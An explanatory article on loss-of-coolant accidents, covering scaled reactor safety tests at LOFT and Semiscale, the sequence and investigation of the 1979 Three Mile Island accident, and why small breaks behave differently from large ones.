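# Three Mile Island and the neglect of small-break accidents in reactor safety testing

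## What is a loss-of-coolant accident, and how do engineers test for one?

In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), water escapes from a nuclear reactor's cooling circuit through a break or an open valve. The water carries heat away from the fuel, so if the reactor loses enough of it, the fuel will overheat and may melt, even after the chain reaction has stopped. The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, was a slow LOCA in which water escaped through a relief valve that stuck open for more than two hours. Until then, American regulators and researchers had focused mostly on a far more violent event, the sudden rupture of the largest pipe in the circuit.

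### The plant

Three Mile Island Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. In this type of reactor, the core consists of tens of thousands of thin metal tubes filled with uranium fuel, standing upright in a thick steel vessel. Pumps drive water up through the core, which heats it, and then through a pipe called the hot leg to a steam generator. There the hot water runs through thousands of narrow tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them, producing steam that drives the turbine. The cooled water in the tubes returns to the vessel through the cold leg. If the main pumps that supply the water outside the tubes stop, a backup supply, the auxiliary feedwater, should take over.

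The water in the cooling circuit is far hotter than 100°C and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure. The pressurizer, a tank connected to the hot leg, maintains that pressure. It holds steam above water. Electric heaters make more steam to raise the pressure, and a cold spray condenses steam to lower it. Operators use the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole circuit holds. This method is reliable as long as the pressurizer is the only part of the circuit that contains steam.

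The pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) sits on top of the pressurizer. It opens when the pressure climbs too high, lets steam out to a drain tank, and should close again when the pressure has dropped. If it stays open, coolant keeps escaping, as it would through a hole in the cooling circuit. Designers therefore put a second valve in line with it, the block valve, which operators can shut from the control room.

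### Why falling pressure makes water boil

The boiling point of water rises with pressure. Reeder and Berta's *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility* describes an experiment in which the circuit started at 15.6 megapascals (MPa), about 155 times atmospheric pressure, with the hot leg at 307°C and the cold leg at 285°C, roughly the conditions in a commercial plant. At that pressure water boils at about 345°C, so the water in the hot leg was about 38°C below its boiling point. Engineers call water in this state subcooled.

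When a hole opens in the circuit, the pressure drops, while the water at first stays about as hot as it was. At around 9.5 MPa the boiling point has fallen to 307°C, the temperature of the water in the hot leg. That water is now saturated, meaning that it is at its boiling point and any further drop in pressure turns some of it to steam without added heat. The cooler water in the cold leg reaches the same state at about 6.9 MPa. From then on the circuit holds a mixture of steam and water, which is much harder to pump, measure and model than water alone.

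According to Reeder and Berta, when a main pipe is severed, the coolant begins to boil and its flow through the core slows, reverses or stalls. Steam then blankets the fuel rods, and their metal cladding heats up.

### Decay heat and emergency cooling

Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat as the radioactive fragments inside it decay. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 percent of full power and is still above 1 percent an hour later. In a plant with a 3,000 MW core (MW here always means heat, not electricity), 1 percent is 30 MW, enough to boil away more than a tonne of water a minute. As long as water covers the fuel rods, boiling keeps them only slightly hotter than the water. Steam alone cools them poorly, so once the water level drops below the top of the core, the exposed cladding heats up. Above about 1,200°C, the zirconium in the cladding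 reacts with steam fast enough to add a great deal of heat, and the reaction gives off hydrogen.

The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) exists to keep that from happening. It puts water back into the reactor, with boron dissolved in it to absorb neutrons, and its parts come into play one after another as the pressure drops:

- High pressure injection (HPI) pumps can force water in while the circuit is still at high pressure. Their flow is modest.
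- Core flood tanks, or accumulators in most other designs, hold water under compressed gas. They need no pump: when the pressure in the circuit drops below the pressure in the tank, the gas pushes the water in. In the LOFT experiments that Reeder and Berta list, the tanks stood at about 4 MPa.
- Low pressure injection pumps deliver very large flows, but only against a pressure of one or two MPa. They refill the vessel and can keep the core cool for as long as necessary.

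A severed main pipe takes well under a minute to lower the pressure enough for all of this equipment to work. With a small opening, the pressure in the circuit may stay above that of the tanks for a long time, during which the core depends on HPI and the steam generators.

### Codes and experiments

Testing such an accident at full size would mean wrecking a power station for each run, and each run would cover only one break in one place. *Analysis of Scaling the Semiscale Mod-3 System to a Pressurized Water Reactor* (Rogers, 1979) was written for EG&G Idaho, the contractor that ran the test facilities for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Rogers writes that the American research programme was shaped by the impracticality of full-scale experiments and by the fact that small ones could hardly serve as direct demonstrations. Engineers therefore run scaled experiments,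 use the results to build and correct computer codes, and then use the codes to calculate what a full-size plant would do.

A code of this kind, such as the RELAP4 program that Rogers used, divides the cooling circuit into connected volumes. It uses conservation laws to calculate, in small time steps, how much water, steam and energy flow in and out of each volume. These laws alone don't determine how fast a steam-covered rod gives up heat or how much a pump weakens when steam enters it, so engineers fit formulas for such effects to measurements. The accuracy of the calculation depends on these formulas and on which effects the modeller includes.

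Engineers obtain the data from two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon or component. For example, experimenters might flood a bundle of hot rods from below. An integral test runs through the whole accident in a scaled model of the whole cooling system, so that the phenomena interact. Integral tests can reveal things that nobody thought to put in the code. Reeder and Berta list "the identification of unexpected thresholds or events" as a purpose of LOFT, along with checking codes.

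Modellers who already know the outcome of a test can adjust a code until it fits, perhaps for the wrong reasons. In a blind prediction, they submit their calculation before they see the results. Calculating a test in advance also gives an estimate of how far the rig itself distorts the outcome. Rogers, for example, compared the advance prediction for one Semiscale test with a second calculation that left out the heat stored in the rig's metal parts.

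Designers still use scaled-down test facilities. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the reactor company Holtec is preparing one at the Idaho National Laboratory, 65 feet tall and about one-third scale, to supply physical data on its planned SMR-300 reactor.

### LOFT and Semiscale

In 1979 the NRC had two integral test facilities, both in Idaho. One of them, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), was a working reactor. In *Research Information Letter #37*, Levine (1978), then director of the NRC's research office, calls it "unique among research projects" because it was a complete pressurized water reactor. He gives its design power as 55 MW, while Reeder and Berta give 50 MW. Its core was 5.5 feet (1.7 m) long, a little under half the length of a commercial core. One loop of pipework, with a steam generator and pumps, represented the three undamaged loops of a four-loop plant. A separate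 loop represented the damaged one and ended in two valves that opened in about 17 milliseconds to simulate the rupture.

Semiscale was much smaller and had no nuclear fuel. Its 1979 version, Mod-3, used 23 electrically heated rods with a combined power of 2 MW in place of the core. Mod-3 was designed to provide data on how emergency water behaves when it is injected into the top of the reactor vessel very early in a large break, as it was in some Westinghouse plants. No existing code could calculate this adequately.

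| | LOFT | Semiscale Mod-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume compared with a full-size plant | 1/60 | 1/1,705 |
| Height compared with a full-size plant | about half | full |
| Volume of the cooling circuit | 7.6 m³ | 0.2 m³ |
| Maximum core power | 50 MW | 2 MW |
| Source of heat | about 1,300 nuclear fuel rods | 23 electrically heated rods |
| Heated length of the rods | 1.7 m | 3.7 m |
| Steam generator and pump in the broken loop | dummies | working |

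The scales and volumes come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's data sheets on the two facilities (OECD NEA for LOFT and OECD NEA for Semiscale). Semiscale's whole circuit held 200 litres, about as much as one oil drum.

Neither facility was a plant shrunk evenly in all directions, and a little arithmetic explains why. The time a circuit takes to empty is roughly the mass of water in it divided by the flow through the break, and that flow is proportional to the area of the break:

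time ≈ mass of water ÷ (flow per unit area × break area)

If every length in a reactor were reduced by a factor of ten, the mass of water would fall by a factor of a thousand but the break area by only a factor of a hundred. The model would empty ten times too fast, and the rods would have a tenth of the time to give up their heat. The designers of both facilities therefore scaled by volume, reducing the water volume, core power and break area by about the same factor so that events in the model take as long as they would in the plant. As a check, multiplying each facility's power by its scale factor gives 3,000 MW (50 MW × 60) and 3,410 MW (2 MW × 1,705), both within the range of a large commercial reactor.

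The match was less close than the scale factors suggest. According to the OECD figures, LOFT at full power held about 50% more water per megawatt than Semiscale did, so its core had more water to boil away before the rods could be exposed.

Volume scaling introduces distortions, and Semiscale had most of them. A rig with 1/1,705 of the volume and the full height has to be about forty times narrower than the plant. Water and steam can move up and down in it much as they would in a reactor, but they have almost no room to move sideways. In a real core, steam may rise in the hot middle while water runs down near the edge, and Rogers says Mod-3 could not simulate such two- and three-dimensional flows. Narrow vessels also have a large wall area for the amount of water they hold. In the top section of the Semiscale vessel, the ratio of surface to volume was about 25 times that of a Westinghouse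 plant, so hot metal could boil water that would have stayed liquid in the plant. The designers lined the vessel with insulators and a thin gap of steam to reduce this effect.

In a report dated April 1979, a month after Three Mile Island, Rogers judged the results good enough to show the important phenomena in one kind of accident, a large break in the cold leg. He considered only that case because the designers had scaled the rig for it. Small breaks needed a separate assessment. *Scaling criteria and an assessment of Semiscale Mod-3 scaling* considers which phenomena matter in these slower accidents and sets out corrective measures that would make Semiscale's results more meaningful.

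LOFT was wider for its height. It had half the height and 1/60 of the volume of a plant, so it was only five or six times narrower, and its heat came from real nuclear fuel. But its short core and low pipework distorted anything that depends on height, such as the weight of a column of water. Its instruments were also better suited to violent events than slow ones. Reeder and Berta put the uncertainty in the measured flow speed at 2.7 metres per second, which is much larger than the speed of the currents that carry heat around a circuit once the pumps have stopped.

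Engineers use both facilities because of these opposite faults. With data from only one, they cannot tell which effects come from the accident and which come from the size and shape of the rig. If a code correctly predicts the results from Semiscale and then from LOFT, which has 28 times the volume, engineers have some reason to trust it for a full plant, which is 60 times larger again. Where results from the two facilities differ, the difference may point to an effect of size or shape that the code must include. LOFT's first experiments, run without nuclear heat, supplied data for such comparisons.

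The argument is weaker where both facilities shared a simplification. Both merged three loops into one, and both had steam generators with U-shaped tubes, like those in Westinghouse plants. In plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island, the hot leg instead rises high above the vessel and bends over at the top, and the water then passes straight down through the steam generator. Babcock and Wilcox's *Multiloop Integral System Test (MIST)*, the specification for a new test facility, says that because of these features, neither existing facilities nor their data could be used to settle questions about small breaks in such plants. The programme behind the new facility began in 1983, four years after the accident.

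## What happened at Three Mile Island, and why did the operators cut the cooling water?

Three Mile Island Unit 2 was one of these Babcock & Wilcox plants. Shortly before 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, it was running at 97 percent of full power. Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were in the control room, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, was in an office behind them. The shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, was elsewhere in the plant with a crew that was clearing clogged resin from a polisher, one of the machines that clean the water on its way to the steam generators. Water had probably leaked into the air line that operates the polishers' valves, and the valves closed. At 36 seconds after 4 a.m., the pumps that feed the steam generators began to shut down.

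### The first eight minutes

The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later, since it would soon have no steam. The steam generators were now taking much less heat out of the cooling circuit, so its water grew hotter and expanded. The water rose in the pressurizer and compressed the steam above it. At 15.5 MPa, about 0.7 MPa above normal, the PORV opened. The pressure kept rising, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction.

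Up to this point the plant had behaved as its designers intended. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) compares these first ten seconds with hundreds of earlier incidents that did no harm. Kemeny chaired the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979.

With the reactor off and the valve open, the pressure dropped. Thirteen seconds into the accident it reached 15.2 MPa, where the PORV should have closed, but the valve stuck open.

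Three auxiliary feedwater pumps had meanwhile started automatically, and one of the operators saw them running. He did not notice that a valve was closed on each of the two lines from the pumps, so no water could reach the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. Faust found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. Workers had closed them two days earlier for a routine test and swore that they had reopened them, but the commission never established when or why the valves came to be closed. It concluded that the eight-minute delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but the closed valves kept one of the two operators busy with the wrong problem.

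The other problem was the water level in the pressurizer, which fell at first as the water in the circuit cooled and shrank. The operators started a pump to add more. After 48 seconds the level began to rise, and kept rising while the pressure went down. At two minutes the pressure dropped sharply and the two HPI pumps came on automatically, putting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute into the circuit. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut one down and cut the other back, so that less than 100 gallons (380 litres) a minute was going in.

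A minute after that, the water in the circuit became saturated. Steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer, which made the level rise further. The operators took this as more evidence that the circuit was too full and began draining water through a pipe called the let-down line.

### Two hours with the valve open

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water, over a third of the circuit's capacity, left through the PORV and the let-down line. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, more than three times what the one throttled pump was adding.

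Shortly after five o'clock the four main pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared that the shaking would damage the pumps and pipes, so they followed their training and stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, 101 minutes into the accident. Until then the pumps had driven enough steam and water past the fuel to carry its heat away. Once the pumps stopped, the steam and water separated, and too little water remained to keep the core covered.

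By about six o'clock, radiation alarms were going off inside the containment building, the reinforced shell around the reactor. Some of the fuel cladding had burst. Around that time, Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site, asked in a telephone conference whether anybody had shut the block valve. Somebody shut it at 6:22. Rogers's question may have been the reason, but Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and that he and his colleagues closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

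Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. Nobody turned HPI back up for almost another hour, and the investigators found no explanation for the delay. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot (3.7 m) core stood above the water. Later calculations put the temperature in parts of it at 1,900 to 2,200°C or more. At 7:20 the operators ran HPI at high flow, but only for 18 minutes. They started it again at 8:26 and kept it running, but the core was not covered until about 10:30.

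The crew still did not have the plant under control. At 11:38 they opened the block valve on purpose and sharply cut high-pressure injection, hoping to lower the pressure enough for the low-pressure equipment to take over. The circuit lost water again and the core was uncovered a second time, though the investigators could not tell how much of it or for how long. The operators gave up the attempt shortly after 3 p.m.

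Investigators got much of this detail by luck, because Babcock & Wilcox had installed a temporary data recorder during the plant's start-up and nobody had removed it. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

### What the control room showed

The panel had a light for the PORV, but it showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, not the valve's position. The operators relied on the light and from then on believed the valve was shut.

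Other instruments could have corrected them. The table below lists the main ones, with what the crew made of each.

| Indication | Cause | How the crew took it |
|---|---|---|
| The drain pipe below the PORV was hot: about 110°C as Zewe remembered it, up to 141°C in the recorded data | Steam and water escaping through the open valve | As heat left over from the valve's brief opening, in a pipe that usually ran hot |
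| From 4:11, high water in the sump of the containment building | Overflow from the drain tank into which the PORV empties | As water of unknown origin; they stopped the sump pumps so as not to send it out of the building |
| From 4:20, a higher neutron count than normal | Steam bubbles in the core, which let more neutrons reach the detectors | They did not see what it meant |
| Rising temperature and pressure in the containment building | Steam from the burst drain tank | They turned on the building's coolers and fans |
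| From shortly after 5:00, violent shaking of the main pumps | Steam in the water | As a danger to the pumps, which they stopped |

The drain pipe's temperature was the most direct clue that the PORV was open, but the operators were used to high readings. Under one emergency procedure, a pipe temperature of 200°F (93°C) was a sign that the PORV was open. Under another, operators were to close the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F (54°C). But the PORV or a valve near it had been leaking slightly for some time, and Zewe testified that he had seen readings of around 198°F in the logs. The plant was therefore routinely running well above the temperature at which its operators should have closed the block valve. On the night of the accident a hot pipe looked normal, and Zewe expected it to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened and shut.

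According to the President's Commission, the plant's emergency procedure for a stuck-open pilot-operated relief valve did not state that there would be a loss-of-coolant accident unless someone closed the block valve. An operator who suspected the relief valve was stuck open would not have learned from the procedure that this was the kind of accident the emergency core cooling system was meant for.

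More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off scale because they were not designed to track an accident, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Pressure and temperature readings were available, but nothing in the room combined them to show that the water was boiling. An operator had to work that out by comparing the temperature with the boiling point at the measured pressure.

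The commission found that these faults predated the accident. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant around the reactor, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but left the problem unresolved. The firm had never systematically evaluated how well the control room would work in a serious accident. After an incident at the plant in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility, Metropolitan Edison, took no corrective action.

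### Why they cut the injection

The light explains why the operators did not know about the leak, but not why they throttled the pumps that were replacing the lost water. They did that because of how they read the pressurizer and what their training had taught them to fear.

Steam at the top of the pressurizer acts as a cushion. If the water in the circuit expands a little, the steam compresses a little, and the pressure changes only moderately. If the pressurizer fills completely with water, the cushion is gone. Water hardly compresses, so a small change in its volume or temperature then causes a large change in pressure, which can damage the equipment. Operators call a circuit in this state solid, and their instructors taught them to keep the plant from "going solid". The HPI pumps were the obvious risk, because they can keep pumping water into a full circuit.

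So when the level climbed fast with two large pumps running, Frederick concluded that the injection was excessive and that the circuit would soon be solid. In his testimony, he gave this as the reason for the cut. The cut was sensible if the pressurizer's level reflected the amount of water in the whole circuit, and nothing in the crew's experience contradicted that assumption. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found the level off the top of the scale and the pressure low. He had never seen the two go in opposite directions, and neither had the operators, in the plant or on the simulator.

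Kemeny writes that the damage from a full pressurizer would have been quite minor, whereas running out of water can destroy the core. But the crew did not believe they were choosing between these dangers, because they did not think the reactor was short of water.

Some instrument readings were evidence against Frederick's interpretation. After HPI started, the pressure kept falling while the coolant temperature stayed constant, as happens when water boils. The commission's investigators thought this should have clearly alerted the crew to a LOCA, and that safety then required them to keep the pumps on.

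The commission's main finding on the physical cause was that HPI would have prevented core damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not throttled it. This rests on calculation, but the flow rates make it plausible. At full flow the pumps put in nearly four tonnes of water a minute. An hour after shutdown, decay heat boils away little more than one tonne a minute, even if the steam generators remove no heat. The throttled flow, less than 0.4 tonnes a minute, would not have replaced the water lost to boiling, even without the additional loss through the open valve.

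### Hydrogen and the damaged core

At 1:50 in the afternoon, people in the control room heard a thud, and an instrument recorded a brief pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch (0.19 MPa, nearly twice atmospheric pressure) inside the containment building. Someone suggested that a ventilation damper had slammed. Michael Ross, a supervisor, looked at the chart within a minute or two, and he and his colleagues thought the spike might be an instrument fault. No one recognised it as burning hydrogen until late the next day.

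The hydrogen had formed when steam reacted with the hot cladding of the uncovered rods, and it had escaped through the PORV into the building. The President's Commission estimated that the reaction had produced 1,000 to 1,300 pounds (450 to 590 kg) of hydrogen and oxidized 44 to 63 percent of the zirconium.

Nobody managing the accident was prepared for this much hydrogen. When the plant applied for its licence, the utility had told the NRC, and the NRC had agreed, that hydrogen in the containment building would not reach a significant concentration for weeks after a large-break LOCA. At Three Mile Island it took less than ten hours. The licensing calculation was for a large break with working emergency cooling, which should leave the cladding hot for only a short time, and did not consider a core that stood partly dry for hours.

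The commission could only estimate the fuel's condition from outside the vessel, and it warned that the extent of the damage would remain uncertain until the core was recovered and examined. It estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the rods, that several feet of the upper core had crumbled into the gaps between the rods, and that the temperature in the top 30 to 40 percent of the core might have passed 2,200°C. The evidence on melting seemed mostly reassuring. According to an NRC study, between zero and a few tons of fuel might have liquefied by dissolving in molten zirconium and its oxide. Argonne National Laboratory judged in an independent analysis that even this mixture was unlikely to have formed. The commission saw no sign that core material hot enough to melt steel had touched the vessel.

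Later inspection showed that the damage was much worse. In 1982 engineers lowered a camera into the vessel and found a cavity about 1.5 m deep where the top of the core had been. In 1985 they found solidified material at the bottom of the vessel. Taking the core apart eventually showed that nearly half of it, some 60 tonnes, had melted, at least ten times the 1979 figure. About 20 tonnes of that had run down to the bottom. The molten material was far hotter than the melting point of steel when it began to flow, but the lower part of the vessel still contained water, and the steel held.

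The vessel and the building contained nearly all of the more dangerous radioactive material. The commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies (a measure of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling circuit. Radioactive noble gases, which do not react with anything in the body, escaped in far larger amounts, between 2.4 and 13 million curies. The largest dose to any member of the public was an estimated 70 millirems, less than a year of natural background radiation, and the commission expected no detectable additional cancers. It found acute, short-lived distress among people who lived nearby. It estimated the cost at a billion dollars or more, assuming the utility could repair the plant, but Unit 2 never ran again.

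### Operator error, or what the operators had learned

Other investigations that followed the accident blamed the operators, and Kemeny admits that it looked that way to his commission too. The equipment faults were minor, and the crew had throttled the one system that would have saved the core. They had a procedure that gave the pipe temperature at which to close the block valve, and the pipe was hotter than that for more than two hours. In September 1977 a PORV had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a sister plant in Ohio, and its crew found the trouble and shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission found that the crew at Three Mile Island had made improper decisions, taken improper actions and failed to take correct ones.

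But the commission refused to call operator error the fundamental cause. According to Kemeny, its view changed at the first public hearing, when the operators and their supervisors all testified under oath that their training had never prepared them for anything like this. They held to that account under hard questioning. They had every reason to defend themselves, but the commission was able to check their testimony. It found that the training simulator, which worked well for ordinary operations, could not reproduce the conditions of the accident at all, so the operators could not have practised for it.

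The rest of the training was no better. Candidates seem to have needed no minimum education, there was no precise curriculum, and the utility and Babcock & Wilcox shared the teaching without clear rules on who would cover what. Neither taught the fundamentals of nuclear power. Kemeny calls the training "a sort of button-pushing school". The President's Commission adds that the procedures for such an accident were very confusing, and that operators could read them in a way that led to the mistakes the crew made. Thirteen months before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned his company in writing that operators might turn off the emergency cooling in these circumstances, but no new instructions followed.

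Derivan offers a more radical defence in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, when his crew also turned off HPI as the pressurizer level rose. He says Babcock & Wilcox had taught them to do this. Its instructors drilled the rule about controlling HPI so hard that a trainee who broke it would fail the certification exam. The rule was right for a leak from the water-filled parts of the circuit, where level and pressure fall together, but the company did not know that it was wrong for a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer. Derivan grants that the operators at Three Mile Island made errors, but argues that they made all of them after their training had led them into conditions the designers had not understood.

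Derivan's best evidence is that about a dozen licensed operators at two plants, 18 months apart, faced the same readings and did the same thing, and none of them objected. A mistake that every crew makes is hard to put down to individual carelessness. He is less convincing about the investigators. He believes they saw that Babcock & Wilcox had misunderstood its own reactor and chose to leave this out, partly because of a coming lawsuit between the plant's owner and the company, but he offers no document or witness for this. The omission is also less complete than he claims, since the President's Commission wrote that the NRC, the utility and its suppliers shared the lack of understanding behind the operators' actions. Derivan also has a stake in the answer, because his own crew made the same choice.

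The case for training as the explanation is very strong for the decision to throttle HPI, four and a half minutes in, because the crew at Davis-Besse made the same decision and the simulator had never shown either crew a situation that called for anything else. It is weaker for the next two hours. Their training had not taught the operators to ignore a hot drain pipe, a flooded sump and a warming building, and the Davis-Besse crew worked out what was wrong in a fraction of the time. Still, Metropolitan Edison had let the pipe run hot for so long that the warning meant little, and the more senior supervisors and engineers who joined the crew during the morning were also slow to see the problem.

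The President's Commission held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible, and judged that with so many deficiencies an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". It also suggested that the control room's deficiencies perhaps arose because its designers had large breaks in mind. A large break is over too quickly for operators to do much about it, so the designers had little reason to ask what operators would need to see during a slow one.

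## Why does a small break behave differently from a large one?

After shutdown, the core gives off the same decay heat whether the break is large or small. A large break lets that heat escape with the water and steam, so the pressure collapses and the core flood tanks and low-pressure pumps can refill the vessel. A small break may let out less heat than the core produces, in which case the pressure stops falling or rises again.

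### The heat balance

When the pressure in a leaking circuit holds steady, the heat going in roughly equals the heat going out:

decay heat ≈ heat carried out through the break + heat absorbed by injected water + heat taken by the steam generators

If more heat leaves than the core supplies, steam condenses and the pressure drops. If less leaves, the water expands and boils, and the pressure rises. Higher pressure pushes more water and steam out through the hole, so the pressure tends to settle where the heat leaving matches the heat supplied. That level is close to atmospheric pressure for a large hole but can be 9 MPa or more for a small one. At such high pressure, only the high-pressure injection (HPI) pumps can add water, and the higher the pressure, the less they deliver and the more the hole loses.

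A reactor circuit can be in heat balance and still be losing water. If the steam generators remove all the decay heat, pressure and temperature can stay steady while the circuit loses more than a tonne of water a minute. Three Mile Island was roughly in this state from the eighth minute, when feedwater returned, until the crew stopped the main pumps.

### Where small breaks begin

In Semiscale's large-break tests, the pressure fell from 15.5 MPa to 0.13 MPa, just above atmospheric, in about 30 seconds (Loomis, *Summary of Semiscale Small Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident Experiments*, 1985). Engineers give the size of a break as a percentage of the pipe's cross-section. A 100 percent break is a hole of equal area, and a 200 percent break is a pipe severed with both ends open.

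Boucher and Dimenna (1983) describe a large break in *Semiscale Mod-2A Intermediate Break Test Series*. Water leaves the circuit so fast that its own inertia drives the flow. The flow through the core reverses and the core empties while the rods still hold much of the heat they stored at full power, so their temperature rises sharply almost at once. The steam generators also empty, which cuts them off from the core early.

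In a small break, gravity drains the circuit from the top down, and the steam generators keep removing heat from the remaining water. The rods have time to lose their stored heat, so if the core dries out later, only decay heat warms them.

To find where small-break behavior gives way to large-break behavior, the experimenters ran cold-leg breaks of 100, 50 and 21.7 percent. The water in the 50 percent test behaved as in a large break, but the rods heated up less severely than in the 100 percent test, because by then they were producing only decay heat. In the 21.7 percent test, both the water and the rods behaved much as they had in an earlier 10 percent test. Boucher and Dimenna put the dividing line between 50 and 21.7 percent. In a full-size plant, a 21.7 percent break is equivalent to a hole about 13 inches (33 cm) across, so even a hole that wide follows the slower small-break pattern.

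Analysts came to treat large and small breaks as separate problems. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they used different computer codes for each, with separate lists of important phenomena and separate supporting data. Westinghouse has since developed a method that covers the whole range of break sizes.

Loomis's account of a 0.4 percent break in Semiscale shows how unevenly the pressure can fall in a slow accident. It dropped quickly at first, because the core's power had gone and the water shrank as it cooled. After about 130 seconds the water in the hot leg began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than water, so the boiling partly made up for the lost fluid, and the pressure fell more slowly. When the water level in the vessel sank to the hot leg, more steam reached the steam generator and condensed, and the pressure fell faster for a while. Then the cooler water in the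 cold leg also began to boil, which slowed the fall again. In somewhat larger breaks, the pressure dropped faster once the level in the broken pipe sank below the hole, which then let out steam instead of water.

A larger break does not always leave less water in the core. When the Semiscale team tested breaks of 2.5, 5 and 10 percent, the 5 percent break left the least water.

Semiscale's narrow pipes had so much surface that for much of a small-break test they lost heat to the surroundings about as fast as the simulated core produced it. This hardly mattered in a test lasting 30 seconds, but in a slow one it removed heat as an extra steam generator would. Power stations have no such extra cooling, so the experimenters had to replace the lost heat with heaters on the pipes or extra power in the core.

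### How small the relief valve was

The PORV at Three Mile Island had an opening of 0.0073 square feet, or 6.8 square centimetres, the area of a round hole a little over an inch (29 mm) across. The smallest cold-leg break that analysts usually considered was about 0.04 square feet, 5.5 times as large.

For the pipe itself, Boucher and Dimenna give 27.5 inches as the diameter equivalent to a 100 percent break in a four-loop plant. That makes an area of 4.1 square feet, or 8.2 with both ends open. The cold legs in Babcock & Wilcox plants of this type were slightly wider, at about 28 inches:

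2 × (π/4) × (28/12)² ≈ 8.6 square feet

A double-ended break of the cold leg was 1,100 to 1,200 times as large as the opening in the stuck valve and about 200 times as large as the smallest break that analysts usually considered.

### Going down in size

NUREG-0565, the NRC's 1980 review of small breaks in Babcock & Wilcox plants, includes a series of progressively smaller breaks with no auxiliary feedwater. Without that water, the steam generators soon boil dry and can no longer remove heat.

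- At 0.07 square feet the pressure falls unaided. The break carries away more heat than the core produces, and the circuit reaches the pressures at which the other cooling systems work.
- At 0.02 square feet the pressure stalls near 1,350 pounds per square inch (9.3 MPa), although HPI is running.
- At 0.01 square feet the pressure does not even drop to the point at which HPI starts automatically, about 11 MPa, until somebody acts.

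A rough calculation shows why the behaviour changes in this range. By a standard rule for steam escaping through a hole, each square foot of opening passes about 1,260 kg of steam per second at 9.3 MPa. Turning a kilogram of water into steam at that pressure takes about 1.36 megajoules (MJ). Multiplying these two figures by the area of an opening gives the most heat it could carry off per second if only steam escaped.

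| Opening | Area (square feet) | Round hole of the same area | Heat carried off as steam at 9.3 MPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the 1980 review | 0.07 | 91 mm | 120 MW |
| Smallest cold-leg break usually analysed | 0.04 | 69 mm | 69 MW |
| Break in the 1980 review | 0.02 | 49 mm | 34 MW |
| Break in the 1980 review | 0.01 | 34 mm | 17 MW |
| PORV | 0.0073 | 29 mm | 13 MW |

Ten minutes after shutdown, the core at Three Mile Island was producing roughly 60 MW. Steam escaping through the largest opening in the table could remove twice that. At 0.02 square feet it would remove little more than half, and cold HPI water would have to absorb the rest. At 0.01 square feet the steam could not remove most of the heat. The smallest break that analysts usually considered could remove 69 MW, just enough on its own, so their calculations stopped close to the size at which a plant begins to need another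 way to remove heat. The estimate overstates the heat removed through all these openings, since a hole in a cold leg releases water for a long time before it releases steam, and water relieves the pressure much less.

A plant may need only simple help to recover from a small break. In one calculation for a Babcock & Wilcox plant with a 0.01 square foot break and no feedwater, the reactor shuts down after 55 seconds and the steam generators are dry after four and a half minutes. At 20 minutes the operators start HPI by hand and the PORV opens, and about five minutes later the plant has stable long-term cooling. The open PORV helps because heat leaves through it while the pumps bring in cold water. The analysts also expected the core to stay covered if the operators only restored auxiliary feedwater within those 20 minutes.

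Another calculation, with an experimental version of the RELAP4 code, was less reassuring. It covered breaks of 0.07 and 0.01 square feet in the same kind of plant and showed that the core could become uncovered with the smaller break. That case included auxiliary feedwater, but the water level in the steam generators was low and only one HPI pump was working, below its normal output. The flow through the circuit stagnated, and the steam generators could no longer remove their share of the heat.

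### The stuck valve, with and without feedwater

The PORV is smaller than any of the breaks in the series and, passing only steam, could remove about a fifth of the decay heat at ten minutes. Yet at Three Mile Island the pressure fell to the HPI starting point within two minutes, which it fails to do in the 0.01 square foot break without feedwater. This is partly because the PORV opens into the top of the pressurizer, so from the start it releases the steam that holds up the pressure. A kilogram of steam at 9.3 MPa takes up about 14 times as much room as a kilogram of water, so losing it lowers the pressure more. The steam generators also still held some water during those two minutes.

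With feedwater, the steam generators can then remove nearly all the heat. In a calculation for a plant that had lost its main feedwater, an auxiliary flow of 500 gallons (1,900 litres) a minute took about three and a half minutes to catch up with the decay heat and the heat stored in the circuit. HPI still has to replace the coolant lost through the open valve, but removing heat is not urgent.

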